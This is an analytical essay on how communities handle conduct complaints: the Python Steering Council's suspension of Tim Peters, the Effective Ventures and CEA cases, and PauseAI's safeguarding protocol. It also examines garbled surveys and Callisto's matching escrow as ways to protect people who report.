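The Python Steering Council's *Three month suspension for a Core Developer* did not name the person but quoted ten reasons from the work group. The first was that the developer had written 47 of the 177 posts in the bylaws discussion, which the work group said had created an atmosphere of "fear, uncertainty, and doubt". Most of the others were much vaguer, such as making light of workplace sexual harassment, using potentially offensive terms, and speculating about other members' motives or mental health. Another was discussing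 bans of community members, which "may be seen as publishing private information without permission". The council gave no links or dates for any of the reasons.

The developer was Tim Peters, a founding member of the foundation, who later told a reporter that it was fine to name him. Withholding his name had not stopped people from guessing. One member guessed from the context but then decided the guess must be wrong, because they could not remember the person making light of sexual harassment. The vague wording had made them imagine something worse than what they had seen.

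The Python Steering Council had already run into trouble with unnamed suspensions. Its *Notification of a three-month ban from Python core development* (2020) was a letter to the banned person, posted to a mailing list without their name. A subscriber called Ivan thought the letter was meant for him, asked which posts were the problem, and said he would probably stop contributing. When the council named the person in another case, a member promptly asked for links to the offending threads.

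### Who had seen what

In replies to the 2024 announcement, a council member explained that some of the relevant conversations were not public. The council had not seen the reports to the work group, except any that reporters had copied to it.

| Who | What they could see |
|---|---|
| Work group members handling the case | The reports and the posts they concerned |
| Steering council | The work group's recommendation, complaints sent directly to the council, and the council's exchange with Peters |
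| Most core developers | Private mailing-list archives and restricted parts of the forum |
| Peters | His own posts and the council's message; by his account, the ten reasons only after he had lost access |
| Everyone else | The announcement and the public posts |

Two work group members who also moderated the forum had abstained from the vote on the recommendation. One of them wrote that members could doubt the charges, or accept them and object to the penalty. The announcement did little to help members judge whether the charges were true, because they could not match most of the charges to anything Peters had written.

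Many replies were hostile. One core developer called Peters's behaviour "exemplary" and said the suspension proved his concerns were valid. Another argued that complaints can justify an investigation but can't serve as evidence for a suspension, and doubted that there was any secret misconduct. A third member rewrote the ten reasons as five plain charges. That version was easier to understand and exposed nobody, though it still had no links.

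Emily Morehouse, who took part in the council's discussions, replied that the list was meant as examples of a communication style that had harmed several people, not as ten separate offences. She said the council had first raised the problem with Peters directly and that he had shown no willingness to change.

Peters gave a different account, which McDonough summarises in *Ban Transparency from Tim Peters*. Peters said that the work group never contacted him and that the council sent a single message, which he read as an objection to who he was. He admitted replying dismissively. The two accounts are compatible, since Morehouse could have been referring to that message and reply. Only the message itself would show whether the council had told Peters what to change.

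### The respondent's claim to know the case

Peters had a stronger claim to the details than the public did, because he had to answer them. Under the Python Software Foundation's procedures as of April 2024, the work group was supposed to send a respondent a neutral description of their behaviour and its impact, but only after it had voted and the moderators had approved the response. If the respondent then supplied more context, the work group could reconsider. The procedures included no step for hearing the respondent before the vote, and no appeal.

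LLVM's committee, by contrast, hears the respondent before it decides. That can make it easier for the respondent to work out who complained, but in Peters's case the extra risk was probably small, because most of the charges seem to have been about posts that many people had read.

McDonough also asked whether anyone outside the council and the work group had complained, and how many had. That November, in a reply to Lemburg's *Changing PEP 13 to remove the CoC responsibility from the SC* (2024), the work group's chair said that core developers had reported the case, but did not say whether any of them sat on the council or the work group.

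Python Software Foundation's *Code of Conduct WG transparency report 2024* partly answered the second question more than a year later. The work group received 20 reports about 16 issues in 2024, with no more than two reports about any one issue. Four cases concerned discussions about the bylaws vote, and the group recommended enforcement in two of them. If Peters's suspension was one of those two and counted as a single issue, at most two reports to the work group led to it. More than two people may still have complained, since one report can be made on behalf of several people and the council received complaints of its own. The figure does not identify anyone, and the work group could have published it much sooner.

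### What changed at Python

Python changed less than Rust. In November 2024 Lemburg, a core developer, proposed removing conduct enforcement from PEP 13, Python's governance document. He wanted the core developers to discuss cases openly among themselves and vote on serious penalties. Several members objected that he had not named a body to take over enforcement. As of August 2026, PEP 13 still listed enforcing the code of conduct among the council's powers, though it also advised the council to set up a conduct committee rather than rule on individual cases.

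Peters had complained during the November debate that the work group didn't publish annual summaries, and it has since started doing so. The Python Software Foundation's *PSF Code of Conduct Working Group Shares First Transparency Report* (2025) said that the group had improved its record-keeping and would publish future reports in the first quarter of each year. The reports show the number and kinds of cases, but they don't let a respondent contest a decision.

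### Arguments for and against publishing the evidence

McDonough's main argument for openness is that secrecy makes it easy to pursue "a personal beef" under the cover of an official process. He doesn't accuse anyone at Python of this, but he points out that nobody elects the work group and that its existing members vote on new ones. The Python Software Foundation's board has some oversight, since the *PSF Code of Conduct Workgroup Charter* requires the group to send it a monthly report. PEP 13 also asks the council to deliberate and vote in public "whenever possible", a rule that Martin (2021) quoted when requesting the deliberations in an earlier case.

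Defenders of the council replied in *Shedding light on a three-month suspension* that core developers who dislike its decisions can vote it out. This is a real check, but it is limited because voters who can't see the evidence have trouble telling a bad decision from a good one, and most people who use the forum have no vote.

The arguments for secrecy are the same as those for having private channels at all. Public debate of a complaint deters the next reporter, and the debate stays in the forum's archive after a three-month suspension ends. In the debate over Lemburg's proposal, one member warned that discussing specific cases openly could harm everyone involved. Another did not want to argue over who was at fault, or to take part in enforcement at all.

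Openness can drive away handlers too. Brett Cannon, a work group member, wrote in Lemburg's thread that he had lost sleep over the public arguments. He was scared to publish *What the PSF Conduct WG does*, which only explains the group's work. He said he would not want to keep volunteering if these arguments became normal.

Neither side had much evidence for its predictions. The critics did not show that anyone had used the process to settle a grudge, and the defenders had no figures showing that publication reduces reporting. Both sides could point to people who had left. The foundation counted 45 people who had quit the mailing list, and Peters said in *Shedding light on a three-month suspension* that one core developer had quit partly over the case and that a Fellow had given up the title.

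The two sides disagreed less than the argument suggested. Peters accepted that it may be unethical to disclose evidence when a reporter wants to stay anonymous, but he complained that the charges against him concerned public posts. The critics seem right on this point, because a link to a public post shows what the respondent wrote and usually doesn't reveal who complained. If the post was aimed at one person, though, readers will naturally suspect that person. A link can also draw new people into an old quarrel, so handlers would need to use judgement. Still, the council could probably have linked to several posts and described the private material in general terms.

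### Ways to check a decision without publishing the file

An audit like Rust's would have suited the procedural questions at Python. Auditors could have read the correspondence and, without naming a reporter, stated whether anyone had warned Peters, whether members with conflicts had withdrawn, and whether any complaints had come from outside the two bodies. They would not have decided whether his conduct deserved a three-month suspension.

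An appeal body with access to the file could decide that. Python has had similar ideas before. PyCon US's *Staff Procedure For Incident Response*, the 2018 rules for Python's main American conference, let respondents appeal to the foundation's board. An older mailing-list post, *Proposal for procedures regarding CoC actions*, suggested a panel of two senior core developers and one more independent person, with a possible appeal to the board. In Peters's case, though, an appeal to the board would have been awkward because he had spent much of the bylaws debate questioning its new power. Rust had the same problem when its core team was both reviewer and interested party.

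Peters wanted professionals from outside the foundation to judge difficult cases. One member objected that such decisions are crucial to how the developers work together, and that "we have to own the decisions ourselves". A project could have an outsider establish the facts and its own members choose the penalty. Either way, more people would read the file. The work group already removes the reporter's identity before sending a recommendation to moderators, and it could do the same for an appeal. The appeal body would then find it harder to judge the reporter's credibility, which matters far more for a private conversation than for public posts.

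Publishing the correspondence with the respondent's consent takes less work. Peters had released the officials from any duty to keep their correspondence with him secret, and McDonough urged them to let him publish it, with redactions if necessary. But a respondent can waive only their own privacy, so if the council's message paraphrased a complaint, the complainant should have a say too. Relying on consent also favours respondents, who can agree to release the letters that help them and refuse the rest, so the handlers would need to be able to add missing context.

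The last option is for the handlers and the respondent to agree on a short public statement, even if they disagree about blame. At Python, such a statement might have said that a core developer wrote 47 of the 177 posts in one discussion, that the council found this disruptive and suspended them for three months, and that the developer disagreed. Readers could have checked the number and formed their own view of the penalty. Reporters should also see the draft, since they may notice an identifying detail that the handlers missed. If the respondent won't agree to a statement, the handlers can publish their own, but they should show it to the respondent first and include a reply.

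## Reports of misconduct in AI safety communities: Effective Ventures and PauseAI

In AI safety communities, a person's job, grant, housing and friends can all come from one small circle, whereas most people who work on Rust or Python earn their living outside the project. Someone who reports a senior member of an AI safety community may therefore depend on that member's friends for their next salary. The people who handle complaints often belong to the same circle.

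Many of these communities overlap with effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and counts risks from AI among its main causes. In February 2023, a board member of Effective Ventures, a charity that ran several of the movement's organisations, resigned after reports of sexual misconduct. A staff member who handled complaints had known about one case since 2021. PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in developing the most powerful AI systems, now has a written protocol for such cases that sets out when the people handling a report may act against the reporter's wishes.

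### A complaint to the respondent's friend

In *EV UK board statement on Owen’s resignation*, Zabel, Beckstead and colleagues identified the board member as Owen Cotton-Barratt. TIME magazine had described him, without naming him, as someone who picked out promising students and steered them towards sought-after jobs. A woman told the magazine that he had arranged for her to fly to Britain for a job interview, that she was surprised to find she would be staying in his home, and that he made a sexual remark when she arrived. His account differed in scope and emphasis, but he accepted that he had made significant mistakes.

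The woman had taken her complaint to Julia Wise in 2021, several years after the visit. Wise was the community liaison at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), one of Effective Ventures' projects. She explained her part in a comment under the statement by Zabel and colleagues. She and Cotton-Barratt were friends, and their families had spent time together. He also sat on Effective Ventures' British board. Wise told the woman about the friendship, and the two went ahead because they "couldn't think of a better option". Recusal would have required handing the case to someone else, which Wise later said became more practical as her team grew.

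### Who knew what, and when

Wise doesn't mention a general promise of secrecy in her account. She and the woman discussed who should know, focusing on Cotton-Barratt's colleagues and the people he might be mentoring. Wise then spoke to him and to some of those colleagues. He apologised to the woman, who told Wise that she felt relieved. Wise and the woman never discussed telling the board, and Wise wrote that the woman "did not request that I not tell the board".

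| When | Who learned something | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| By 2021 | Wise | A concern about Cotton-Barratt, from a third party |
| 2021 | Wise | The job-interview complaint, from the woman herself |
| 2021 | Several of his colleagues, including Toby Ord, who was also on the British board | Enough about that complaint to step in if something similar happened |
| 2021 | Nicole Ross, Wise's new manager | That there were concerns, with few details |
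| Later | Wise | Another case, from a woman she asked on a hunch |
| A few months before February 2023 | Wise | A more recent case, from Cotton-Barratt himself |
| 3 February 2023 | The full British and American boards | That the TIME account was about him, but not who the woman was |

So confidentiality was not the reason the complaint didn't reach the board in 2021. One board member, Ord, knew part of the story, but Wise had told him as a colleague of Cotton-Barratt's at an Oxford research institute, and she doesn't remember whether they discussed the board. When the same few people hold several posts, a handler can easily tell someone because of one role without thinking about their others.

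Once the article appeared, Wise and Ross decided that the boards should know the respondent was Cotton-Barratt, who had agreed that Wise should make this decision. He resigned on 11 February. A reader asked whether anyone would ever have investigated him without the article, and Wise replied that she hoped she would eventually have told the board, but that she might not have.

### What the outside investigation found

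The two boards hired the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills to examine Cotton-Barratt's conduct and how Wise's team had handled it. The firm interviewed Cotton-Barratt, Wise, Ross, Ord and several women. In January 2024 the boards published their conclusions in Effective Ventures' *EV investigation into Owen and Community Health*. They found that he had repeatedly expressed sexual or romantic interest in younger and less influential women, and banned him from the charity's activities for two years, starting from his resignation. He called the overall impression broadly accurate and apologised.

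The boards said the community health team had handled some reports reasonably and others badly, and that none of its mistakes were intentional. They had no clear evidence that friendship had biased Wise. But she had no formal way to hand the case to someone else, and the appearance of bias damaged the credibility of her work. No policy told her when to alert the boards, and few people could check her decisions, since her manager knew only some of the facts. The team had also not tried hard enough to get more information from at least one of the women.

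Wise had told Cotton-Barratt that his behaviour was inappropriate before some of the later incidents. Reporters often want a private conversation of this kind, but it did not stop him from repeating the behaviour.

The investigators also had to protect their own sources. Several interviewees had asked for anonymity, so the investigators left their detailed interview notes out of the report, which only the boards and their lawyers read. Effective Ventures admitted that its public summary gave some conclusions without the evidence behind them, and advised readers to give those conclusions less weight. It published the summary anyway, partly because its projects were about to become independent organisations that would not have access to all the facts and would have to rely on the summary as a warning.

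Cotton-Barratt saw a draft and questioned the finding that, in at least one case, he had kept trying to contact someone after being asked to stop. He wrote that he could not give the boards his evidence without compromising her anonymity, because as far as he knew the investigators had her name and the boards did not. Investigators can avoid this problem by showing the respondent each draft finding before they finish. They can then examine a reply that contains names and pass on only their conclusion.

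### The rules that changed

The boards ordered the community health team to write policies on conflicts of interest and on when to tell senior people about a case, and required the charity's lawyers to approve them. The team also made changes of its own. Wise wrote that caseworkers now met monthly to check that they were following the new practices. In one difficult case, two of them wrote down their questions and proposals separately before comparing them, which makes it harder for one person's friendship to decide the outcome. The team also began building a system to flag when different caseworkers receive complaints about the same person, and was working out how to get an independent opinion on complaints about the charity's leaders.

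The boards now also consult the community health team, which handles complaints, before they appoint a new member. This could have helped in 2020, when Cotton-Barratt joined, if anyone had complained by then. But if a caseworker has promised a reporter not to share a complaint about a candidate, the caseworker can either break the promise or let the appointment go ahead, and even a refusal to comment gives the board a strong hint.

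The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Community health team confidentiality policy* (2024), which took effect that August, details what the team will keep secret for people who report concerns. Reporters can ask the team to keep their identity even from other caseworkers, to give the respondent only an agreed summary, or to do nothing unless someone else complains. The last option is a manual version of an escrow that holds a report until another arrives. If the team wants to do more and the reporter refuses, the team commits to "follow your wishes".

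The exceptions are wide, however. The team may use a report against the reporter's wishes if someone is in serious danger, and says it has done so once since it began work in 2015. It may also have to tell others at CEA or Effective Ventures about a possible crime or other serious misconduct by anyone "associated with effective altruism or EV", which covers nearly everyone a member of the movement might report. The charity may discipline an employee who is reported even if the reporter objects, and may have to inform the regulator about a serious concern involving a trustee. In practice the exceptions may be narrower. The team says the charity's lawyers very rarely ask for identifying details, and that as far as it knows the charity has shared private information from the team for legal reasons only once, with the consent of everyone concerned.

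If the policy had existed in 2021, the woman would have learned, before naming anyone, that a complaint about a board member might go further than she wished. Wise would also have had a written reason to tell the charity's lawyers.

### Eleven readers and one person left out

A later case at CEA had the opposite problem, with sensitive information shared too widely. *CEA's response to sexual harassment* (Fran, 2026) describes a document that a colleague wrote about Fran in November 2024, which included an account of a sexual assault on her unrelated to work. The colleague sent it to five people, including HR and the chief executive, and at least 11 of about 50 employees eventually had access to it.

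Nobody officially told Fran that the document existed. One recipient told her informally and asked her not to let the personnel department find out. Fran then contacted the community health team. As she understands it, the team tried to step in, but CEA said it was a personnel matter. By her account, nobody took protective steps for about nine months.

After she complained formally, outside lawyers found that the document met the definition of harassment, but CEA did not let her see the document before they reached that finding. A second investigator criticised this, and found that the conduct was sexual harassment under British law and that CEA had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. The chief executive later apologised to her in writing, and CEA agreed to a settlement without a confidentiality clause, which left her free to publish her account.

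Organisations often promise to share reports only with people who "need to know". At CEA, senior managers could read the document and do nothing with it, while the person it described had the strongest reason to see it. Handlers who apply this rule should be able to say what each reader is supposed to do with the information. The case also shows that an internal community health team may be able to investigate volunteers and outside members but has little power when its employer tells it to stay out.

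### How PauseAI's protocol works

PauseAI's *Safeguarding Protocol* covers everyone at the group's events and in its online spaces, including people under 18. It deals with harm to people, so it is not a channel for reporting dangerous AI models. In an emergency, people should first call the emergency services. Otherwise, anyone who sees or experiences harm should email the Designated Safeguarding Contact, who receives and acts on all such reports. The person reporting should write down what they saw or heard as soon as possible, using the affected person's own words, and should not investigate.

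Many people will talk to their local chapter leader first. The protocol tells that leader to listen, avoid leading questions, ask what the person would like to happen, and write a summary, ideally within an hour. The leader sends the summary to the safeguarding address and then deletes any notes from their devices. Within a week, they should update the person on their progress.

The safeguarding contact acknowledges the report, checks for immediate danger, and decides whether to involve the police or child protection services. While assessing the case, the contact can order two people to stay apart or suspend someone temporarily, without deciding who is at fault. Final measures range from an informal conversation to a permanent ban. The contact records what happened, what action they took and why. Only the contact, a deputy and specified senior staff may open the records, and nobody may keep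 them in the group's general workspace or in shared volunteer folders.

This is a sensible design for a volunteer group because it quickly limits who holds sensitive notes to a few people. But the "secure channel" is an ordinary email address, so a chapter leader who deletes the original notes will probably still have a copy in their sent mail, which the protocol doesn't cover.

PauseAI's *Sexual Harassment Policy* adds a formal complaints process. The safeguarding contact replies within three working days, interviews both parties and any witnesses, and summarises the allegations for the respondent if formal action is necessary. According to the policy, the circumstances may identify the reporter even if PauseAI withholds their name. The contact then decides the outcome, consulting senior leaders where appropriate.

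The most serious gap concerns complaints about those leaders. Both documents state that an independent route "must always be available", but they list the outside adviser's name as "to be confirmed". The same adviser is supposed to hear from reporters who are unhappy with the outcome of a complaint. Until PauseAI names the adviser, a person with a complaint like the one in 2021, about someone near the top, has nowhere independent to take it.

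The protocol doesn't state when or why PauseAI adopted it. An older index of PauseAI's website lists a December 2025 protest but no safeguarding protocol, so the group probably published it around the end of 2025 or later. In February 2026, PauseAI UK ran two days of workshops in Brussels for organisers from around the world. The protocol requires a safeguarding contact or deputy at events of that length, but there is no evidence that the workshops prompted its adoption. PauseAI doesn't seem to have published any cases handled under the protocol, so there is no evidence yet of how it works in practice.

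### When a handler may override the reporter

Both organisations say they try to respect a reporter's wishes, but keep the right to act without consent. PauseAI claims that right more openly and in more situations.

| Situation | Centre for Effective Altruism, 2024 policy | PauseAI |
|---|---|---|
| An adult reporter refuses further steps | Follows the reporter's wishes unless an exception applies | Tries to respect them, but may act if others are at risk |
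| Someone is in serious danger | May warn that person or tell the authorities | May act and tell the authorities |
| A child is at risk | May have to share information under British law | Must tell the safeguarding contact at once |
| The reporter withdraws the complaint | No specific rule | May continue if it sees an ongoing risk to others |
| Published record of overriding a reporter | Once, because of serious danger | None |

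PauseAI's protocol lists five grounds for acting without consent: a safeguarding concern, a risk of serious harm, unlawful conduct, a risk to a minor, and a risk to the wider community. The first is circular, because every report under a safeguarding protocol is a safeguarding concern. The sexual harassment policy omits that ground, but the risk to the wider community is almost as broad, since anyone who has harassed one member might harass another. Reporters should assume that PauseAI can act on almost any serious report without consent.

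One argument for strict confidentiality is that reporters have to live with the consequences of a report and usually know better than a handler what those would be. They may also fear a harsher outcome than they want. In a comment on the statement by Zabel and colleagues, one woman wrote that she would now be scared to report misconduct because people might feel obliged to react very strongly. She said she would want the kind of private steps Wise had taken in 2021. Another woman agreed and said she would now never report anything to the community health team. Only two people made these comments, and they wrote during a scandal, but their worry is reasonable. If people lose control of a complaint once they make it, some will keep quiet, and the handler can't protect anyone from misconduct that goes unreported.

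The argument for a duty to warn is that a reporter may know only part of what has happened. By early 2023 Wise knew of four situations involving the same man, and she later said that she should have taken the pattern more seriously. A woman who is satisfied with a private apology cannot decide that it is enough for the next person. British health services have a similar principle. Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys NHS Foundation Trust's *Sharing Information confidentiality and consent policy* (2021) tells staff that sharing information can matter as much as keeping it confidential, and warns that lives may be lost if they fail to share it. The comparison is limited because a nurse usually passes information to another professional with a legal duty to keep it private, while a community handler may be passing it to the respondent's friends.

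The duty to warn seems stronger in the Effective Ventures case, partly because a warning would have done the reporter so little harm. Cotton-Barratt had apologised to her, so he already knew who had complained. In 2021 Wise could have told the board about his behaviour without naming the woman, as Wise did two years later. Some board members might have guessed who the woman was, but the board could have reconsidered his role or asked someone independent to look for other complaints.

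A handler should therefore decide separately whether to warn others about the respondent and whether to reveal the reporter. A continuing risk to other people can justify a limited warning even if the reporter would prefer silence. Revealing who complained needs a much stronger reason, such as immediate danger that nothing else can reduce. Separating the two decisions helps less when the respondent doesn't yet know about the complaint and only one person could have made it, because any warning that reaches the respondent then identifies the reporter. The handler should then at least tell the reporter before acting, so that the reporter can prepare. Neither organisation promises this in its policy.

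The handler can often avoid the conflict by asking for permission. The women might well have agreed if Wise had asked to consult a colleague or hand over the case. She included her failure to ask in the list of mistakes she posted under the summary by Effective Ventures.

### Stating the limits before the reporter speaks

People can consent to the limits of confidentiality only if they know them before they confide in someone. The Centre for Effective Altruism attributes some of its past confidentiality mistakes to caseworkers who did not discuss what confidentiality a person expected. Its policy now invites people to ask about confidentiality through an anonymous form before they share anything sensitive.

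It also offers an unusual way to check whether one of the exceptions applies. Someone who wants to complain about a person, but isn't sure whether that person works for Effective Ventures, can email the team's assistant from a throwaway address and ask. They can include other names to hide which one they mean, and the assistant promises not to pass any of them on. Before deciding whether to say more, they can also describe a hypothetical case to a caseworker and ask whether the team would have to report it.

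The drawback is that some people will check, learn that the respondent works for the charity, and say nothing, so the channel loses reports about the people with the most power over others. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. Letting people check first is still better than surprising them after they report, because someone who feels betrayed will probably warn friends not to use the channel, while someone who decides against reporting can change their mind later.

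PauseAI's protocol gives chapter leaders a short script for this purpose and suggests carrying it on a card. The leader promises to keep the matter as private as possible but adds, "I may need to share it with the safeguarding lead". The wording is clear and kind, but it begins by thanking the person for telling the leader what happened, so the warning comes after the person has spoken. PauseAI could fix this by adding a warning at the top of the card for the leader to give as soon as someone asks to talk in private.

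## Hiding who reported: randomised answers and matching escrows

In the cases so far, a reporter's safety has depended mostly on handlers keeping their promises. Two other designs rely less on this. A survey can randomly change some answers so that nobody reading the results can tell who complained. An escrow can keep a report locked until someone else names the same person. Both have serious gaps, because the survey can't show what happened to any particular person and a report in escrow may never be released.

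### A survey in two garment factories

In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2024) conducted a phone survey of 2,245 workers at two plants of a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. About 80% of the company's workers are women, and more than 90% of its managers are men. Senior managers suspected they knew about only a small part of the harassment. An outside research institute made the calls and told workers that senior managers would see the results.

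The interviewers read out lists of specific actions and asked whether the worker's line supervisor had done any of them in the past year. The lists covered threats, physical harassment and sexual harassment. Boudreau and colleagues randomly divided the workers into nine groups, which received different combinations of three changes to an ordinary survey:

- Hard garbling. The survey system recorded "yes" for about a fifth of the workers who answered "no". It never changed a "yes".
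- Fewer identifying questions. The interviewer did not ask for the worker's production line or supervisor.
- Rapport. The interviewer spent time building trust, in the longer version by describing a related experience of their own.

Only garbling clearly increased reporting. The relative increases in the last column come from Boudreau and colleagues, who corrected for the false "yes" answers. The ranges are 95% intervals calculated from the standard errors.

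| Supervisor's behaviour | Workers reporting it when asked directly | Increase with garbling, in percentage points | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 (0.4 to 8.7) | 45% |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 4.4 (0.7 to 8.1) | 290% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 4.8 (1.0 to 8.6) | 271% |

The very large percentage increases for physical and sexual harassment come partly from very low starting rates. In percentage points, all three increases are about the same size, and the ranges are wide. There is good evidence that garbling increased reporting, but much weaker evidence that it almost quadrupled the reporting rate.

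It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the garbling itself. Workers in the garbled groups heard that the system made it safe to report a problem and that their answers were "fully protected". The script for direct questions had no such reassurance, so some workers may have responded to the wording rather than the statistical protection.

Nobody could check the extra reports against what had happened, though other evidence suggests that direct questions miss many cases. In a 2017 survey of 1,500 garment workers, 20% said they had witnessed physical harassment at work, but only 1% said they had experienced it.

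In a 2022 draft, Boudreau and colleagues found that leaving out identifying questions increased reports of physical harassment by 279%, but in later versions of the study the effect was no longer statistically significant. A project that drops such questions may therefore gain little, and it can no longer tell which team has the problem.

### How a false "yes" protects a real one

Suppose 1,000 people take a garbled survey, and 50 of them have a complaint and say so. The other 950 answer "no", but the system records 20% of those answers, or 190, as "yes". The results then show 240 complaints. Someone who steals the file and picks one of the 240 recorded complainants at random has about a 21% chance of picking a person who really complained.

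The general formula is short. If r is the true rate of "yes" answers and p is the share of "no" answers that the system switches, the recorded rate y is

y = r + (1 − r)p

The first term is the real complaints and the second is the switched answers. Solving for r gives

r = (y − p)/(1 − p)

In the example, y is 24% and p is 20%, so r is 4% divided by 80%, which is 5%. The organisation learns the overall rate without knowing which people complained.

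The protection is only partial. Before seeing the file, a vengeful manager would put the chance that a given worker had complained at 5%, and a recorded "yes" would raise that to 21%. A manager willing to punish five people in order to punish one complainant would not be deterred. Switching half of the "no" answers to "yes" would reduce the 21% to under 10% but make the estimate of the true rate less precise.

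Garbling also protects only the recorded answer. The interviewer hears the real one and, in the script, promises that nobody "aside from me" will ever know it. An online survey could avoid this problem by garbling answers on the respondent's own device before sending them, if respondents trusted the software.

Warner proposed a method of randomising answers in 1965. Hard garbling has the system do the randomising, but in Warner's method respondents do it themselves, for example by privately rolling a die to decide whether to answer the sensitive question or a harmless one. Boudreau and colleagues cite evidence that people often ignore such instructions and give the least sensitive answer.

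### Why small groups get poor estimates

Garbling adds noise, and a small group has few answers to average it out. If the system switches each "no" independently, the standard error of the estimated rate is

√(y(1 − y)/n)/(1 − p)

where n is the number of people who answer. With a true rate of 5% and a switching rate of 20%, that is about 7.5 percentage points for 50 people and 1.2 for 2,000. A project with 50 contributors would expect 12 recorded complaints but could easily get 9 or 15. Nine would imply a true rate of −2.5%, which is impossible, and 15 would imply 12.5%.

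Boudreau and colleagues reduce the noise with "blocked garbling", which fixes the number of answers the system may switch. In the simplest version, the system chooses exactly 10 of the 50 people in advance and records them as "yes" whatever they say. The other 40 answers are recorded accurately, and the project can subtract the 10 from the total number of "yes" answers.

| People answering | Standard error, direct questions | Each "no" switched independently | Exactly one person in five preselected |
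|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.1 points | 7.5 points | 3.4 points |
| 2,000 | 0.5 points | 1.2 points | 0.5 points |

This nearly removes the loss of precision, but the direct-question column assumes that people answer honestly, and even then 50 people are too few to measure a 5% rate well. Blocking also protects respondents less if the data leak. If a team has five members and everyone knows that the system preselected exactly one, at least one of two recorded complaints must be real. The probability that each of those two people complained is then slightly over 50%.

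A large open-source project could use a garbled survey to estimate how much misconduct its conduct committee never hears about. It could ask every contributor whether a maintainer had harassed them or pressured them to hide a failed safety test. If the estimated number of people affected were well above the number of reports, the committee would know that people were staying silent.

The survey would not justify action against any particular person. In a seven-person team with no harassment, switching each answer independently with 20% probability produces an average of 1.4 recorded complaints, so a leader who disciplined supervisors because of those complaints would punish innocent people.

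The experiment also doesn't show what would happen if a company ran such a survey for years. Boudreau and colleagues warn that managers might retaliate more severely against anyone they suspect, to make up for being less sure who complained. Workers might also start making false accusations against managers who behave well. Either change would make it hard to tell whether a fall in complaints meant less harassment.

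### Holding a report until a second one arrives

Someone who wants a particular person investigated needs a different design. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) starts from the "first-mover disadvantage". The first person to accuse someone takes most of the risk, so several people with the same complaint may each wait for another to go first.

In an allegation escrow, each person gives a complaint to a trusted intermediary and asks them to pass it to the authorities only if at least one other person accuses the same individual, so that the complaints arrive together. Ayres and Unkovic suggest using escrows for whistleblowing as well as sexual harassment. In the manual version at the Centre for Effective Altruism, a caseworker reads the first complaint when it arrives.

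Independent complaints can also make each other more believable. Doleac (2026) makes this argument in *A Terrible Human Problem* for Callisto, a US nonprofit that runs an escrow for survivors of sexual assault and harassment. The argument holds only if the complaints are independent, and two friends who agreed on a story would also produce a match.

### How Callisto finds a match

Callisto's current service, Callisto Vault, is open to anyone in the United States with an active email address ending in .edu, which mostly means students and staff at colleges and universities. According to Callisto and an interview with its chief executive, Tracy DeTomasi, in Tech Matters' *Breaking the Silence*, matching works like this:

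1. A survivor enters the state where the incident happened, their own contact details, and at least one unique identifier for the perpetrator, such as a phone number, email address or social media handle.
2. The software encrypts the entry before it reaches Callisto's servers.
3. If another survivor enters the same identifier, the system alerts Callisto. Staff can see the survivors' state, school and any accessibility needs, but not who they are or whom they named.
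4. Callisto assigns the case to a Legal Options Counselor, who has a legal duty of confidentiality and can read the matched entries.
5. The counselor checks the match and then contacts each survivor separately. Either can refuse to talk.
6. The counselor explains the options, which include going to the police, suing, and complaining to the university.
7. If both survivors agree and it is safe, the counselor puts them in touch with each other.

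Callisto does not investigate allegations or report them to anyone, whereas in Ayres and Unkovic's example a match sends the complaints straight to the authorities. Callisto gives survivors more control, but a match may lead to no action, and the perpetrator may go on to harm someone else.

The counselor's check also protects survivors from the people they name. Arrieta and Crivellini Eger (2026) report that assailants often enter their own social media handles, presumably to see whether anyone has reported them. If the system announced matches automatically, they would find out.

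An open-source project would find this harder to prevent because anyone can create a new pseudonymous account. A respondent could use one to test the escrow, and a person with a grudge could use two to fake a match. Callisto's email requirement makes both more difficult. A project could accept entries only from accounts with a record of contributions, but that would exclude newcomers, who are among those most likely to need protection.

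### Does Callisto work?

Callisto doesn't seem to publish how many people use its service or how many matches it has made. Callisto's *Our Impact* states that survivors in 49 states have created accounts since the service opened to every US college in autumn 2023, and that some matches involved three or more survivors. It also reports that 75% of users felt better emotionally after using the platform, but not how many people were surveyed. Callisto's *Revolutionizing Support for Survivors of Sexual Assault* gives an older figure of more than half a million students on 38 campuses who had access by the end of the 2021–22 academic year, whether or not they used the service.

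The most impressive result comes from an earlier, university-hosted version. Arrieta and Crivellini Eger cite a 2018 Callisto report in which users were six times more likely to report an assault. But people who seek out a reporting website may already be more willing to report, so the comparison doesn't show that the website caused the difference.

DeTomasi told Tech Matters that connecting survivors could reduce sexual assault at colleges by 59%. The figure appears to rest on an estimate that repeat offenders commit 90.8% of campus assaults and average 5.8 each. If they all stopped after their second assault, the reduction would be 90.8% × 3.8/5.8, or about 59%. For that to happen, each offender's first two victims would both have to use Callisto, and what they did next would have to stop the offender.

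An escrow's chance of finding a match depends heavily on how many people use it. Suppose someone has harmed six people, and each independently has a 10% chance of entering the offender's name. The chance of at least two entries is only 11%. If each has a 50% chance, it is 89%. With three victims and a 10% chance each, the chance of a match is about 3%. An escrow in a small community would therefore need nearly everyone to know about it and trust it.

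A matching escrow can't help someone who is the only victim, and the Bangladeshi data suggest that this is common for some kinds of abuse. In their 2022 draft, Boudreau and colleagues estimated that among teams with at least one report of any kind of harassment, 57% had two or more. For physical harassment alone, the figure was 13.5%. An escrow that matched only complaints of the same kind would miss most victims of physical harassment.

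Whoever runs the escrow must also want it to succeed. Callisto first tried to sell its matching system to the university offices that handle sex discrimination complaints. DeTomasi believes universities did not want to identify repeat offenders, because doing so leads to lawsuits and bad publicity. Her interviewer, a former chair of Callisto's board, recalled that some offices signed up and then didn't promote the service. An AI company that ran an escrow for complaints about its own managers would have the same conflict of interest.

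An independent escrow can also run out of money. In late 2024 Callisto announced that it would close unless it could raise about $1 million, a year's operating costs. About two months later, it said that donors had saved it and that survivors could again create accounts and enter the matching system. The stored entries stayed encrypted throughout, but if Callisto had closed, people waiting for a match would have lost their chance of one. A volunteer project should decide in advance who would take over its escrow, or how it would tell people to report some other way.

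### Why an urgent safety report should not wait

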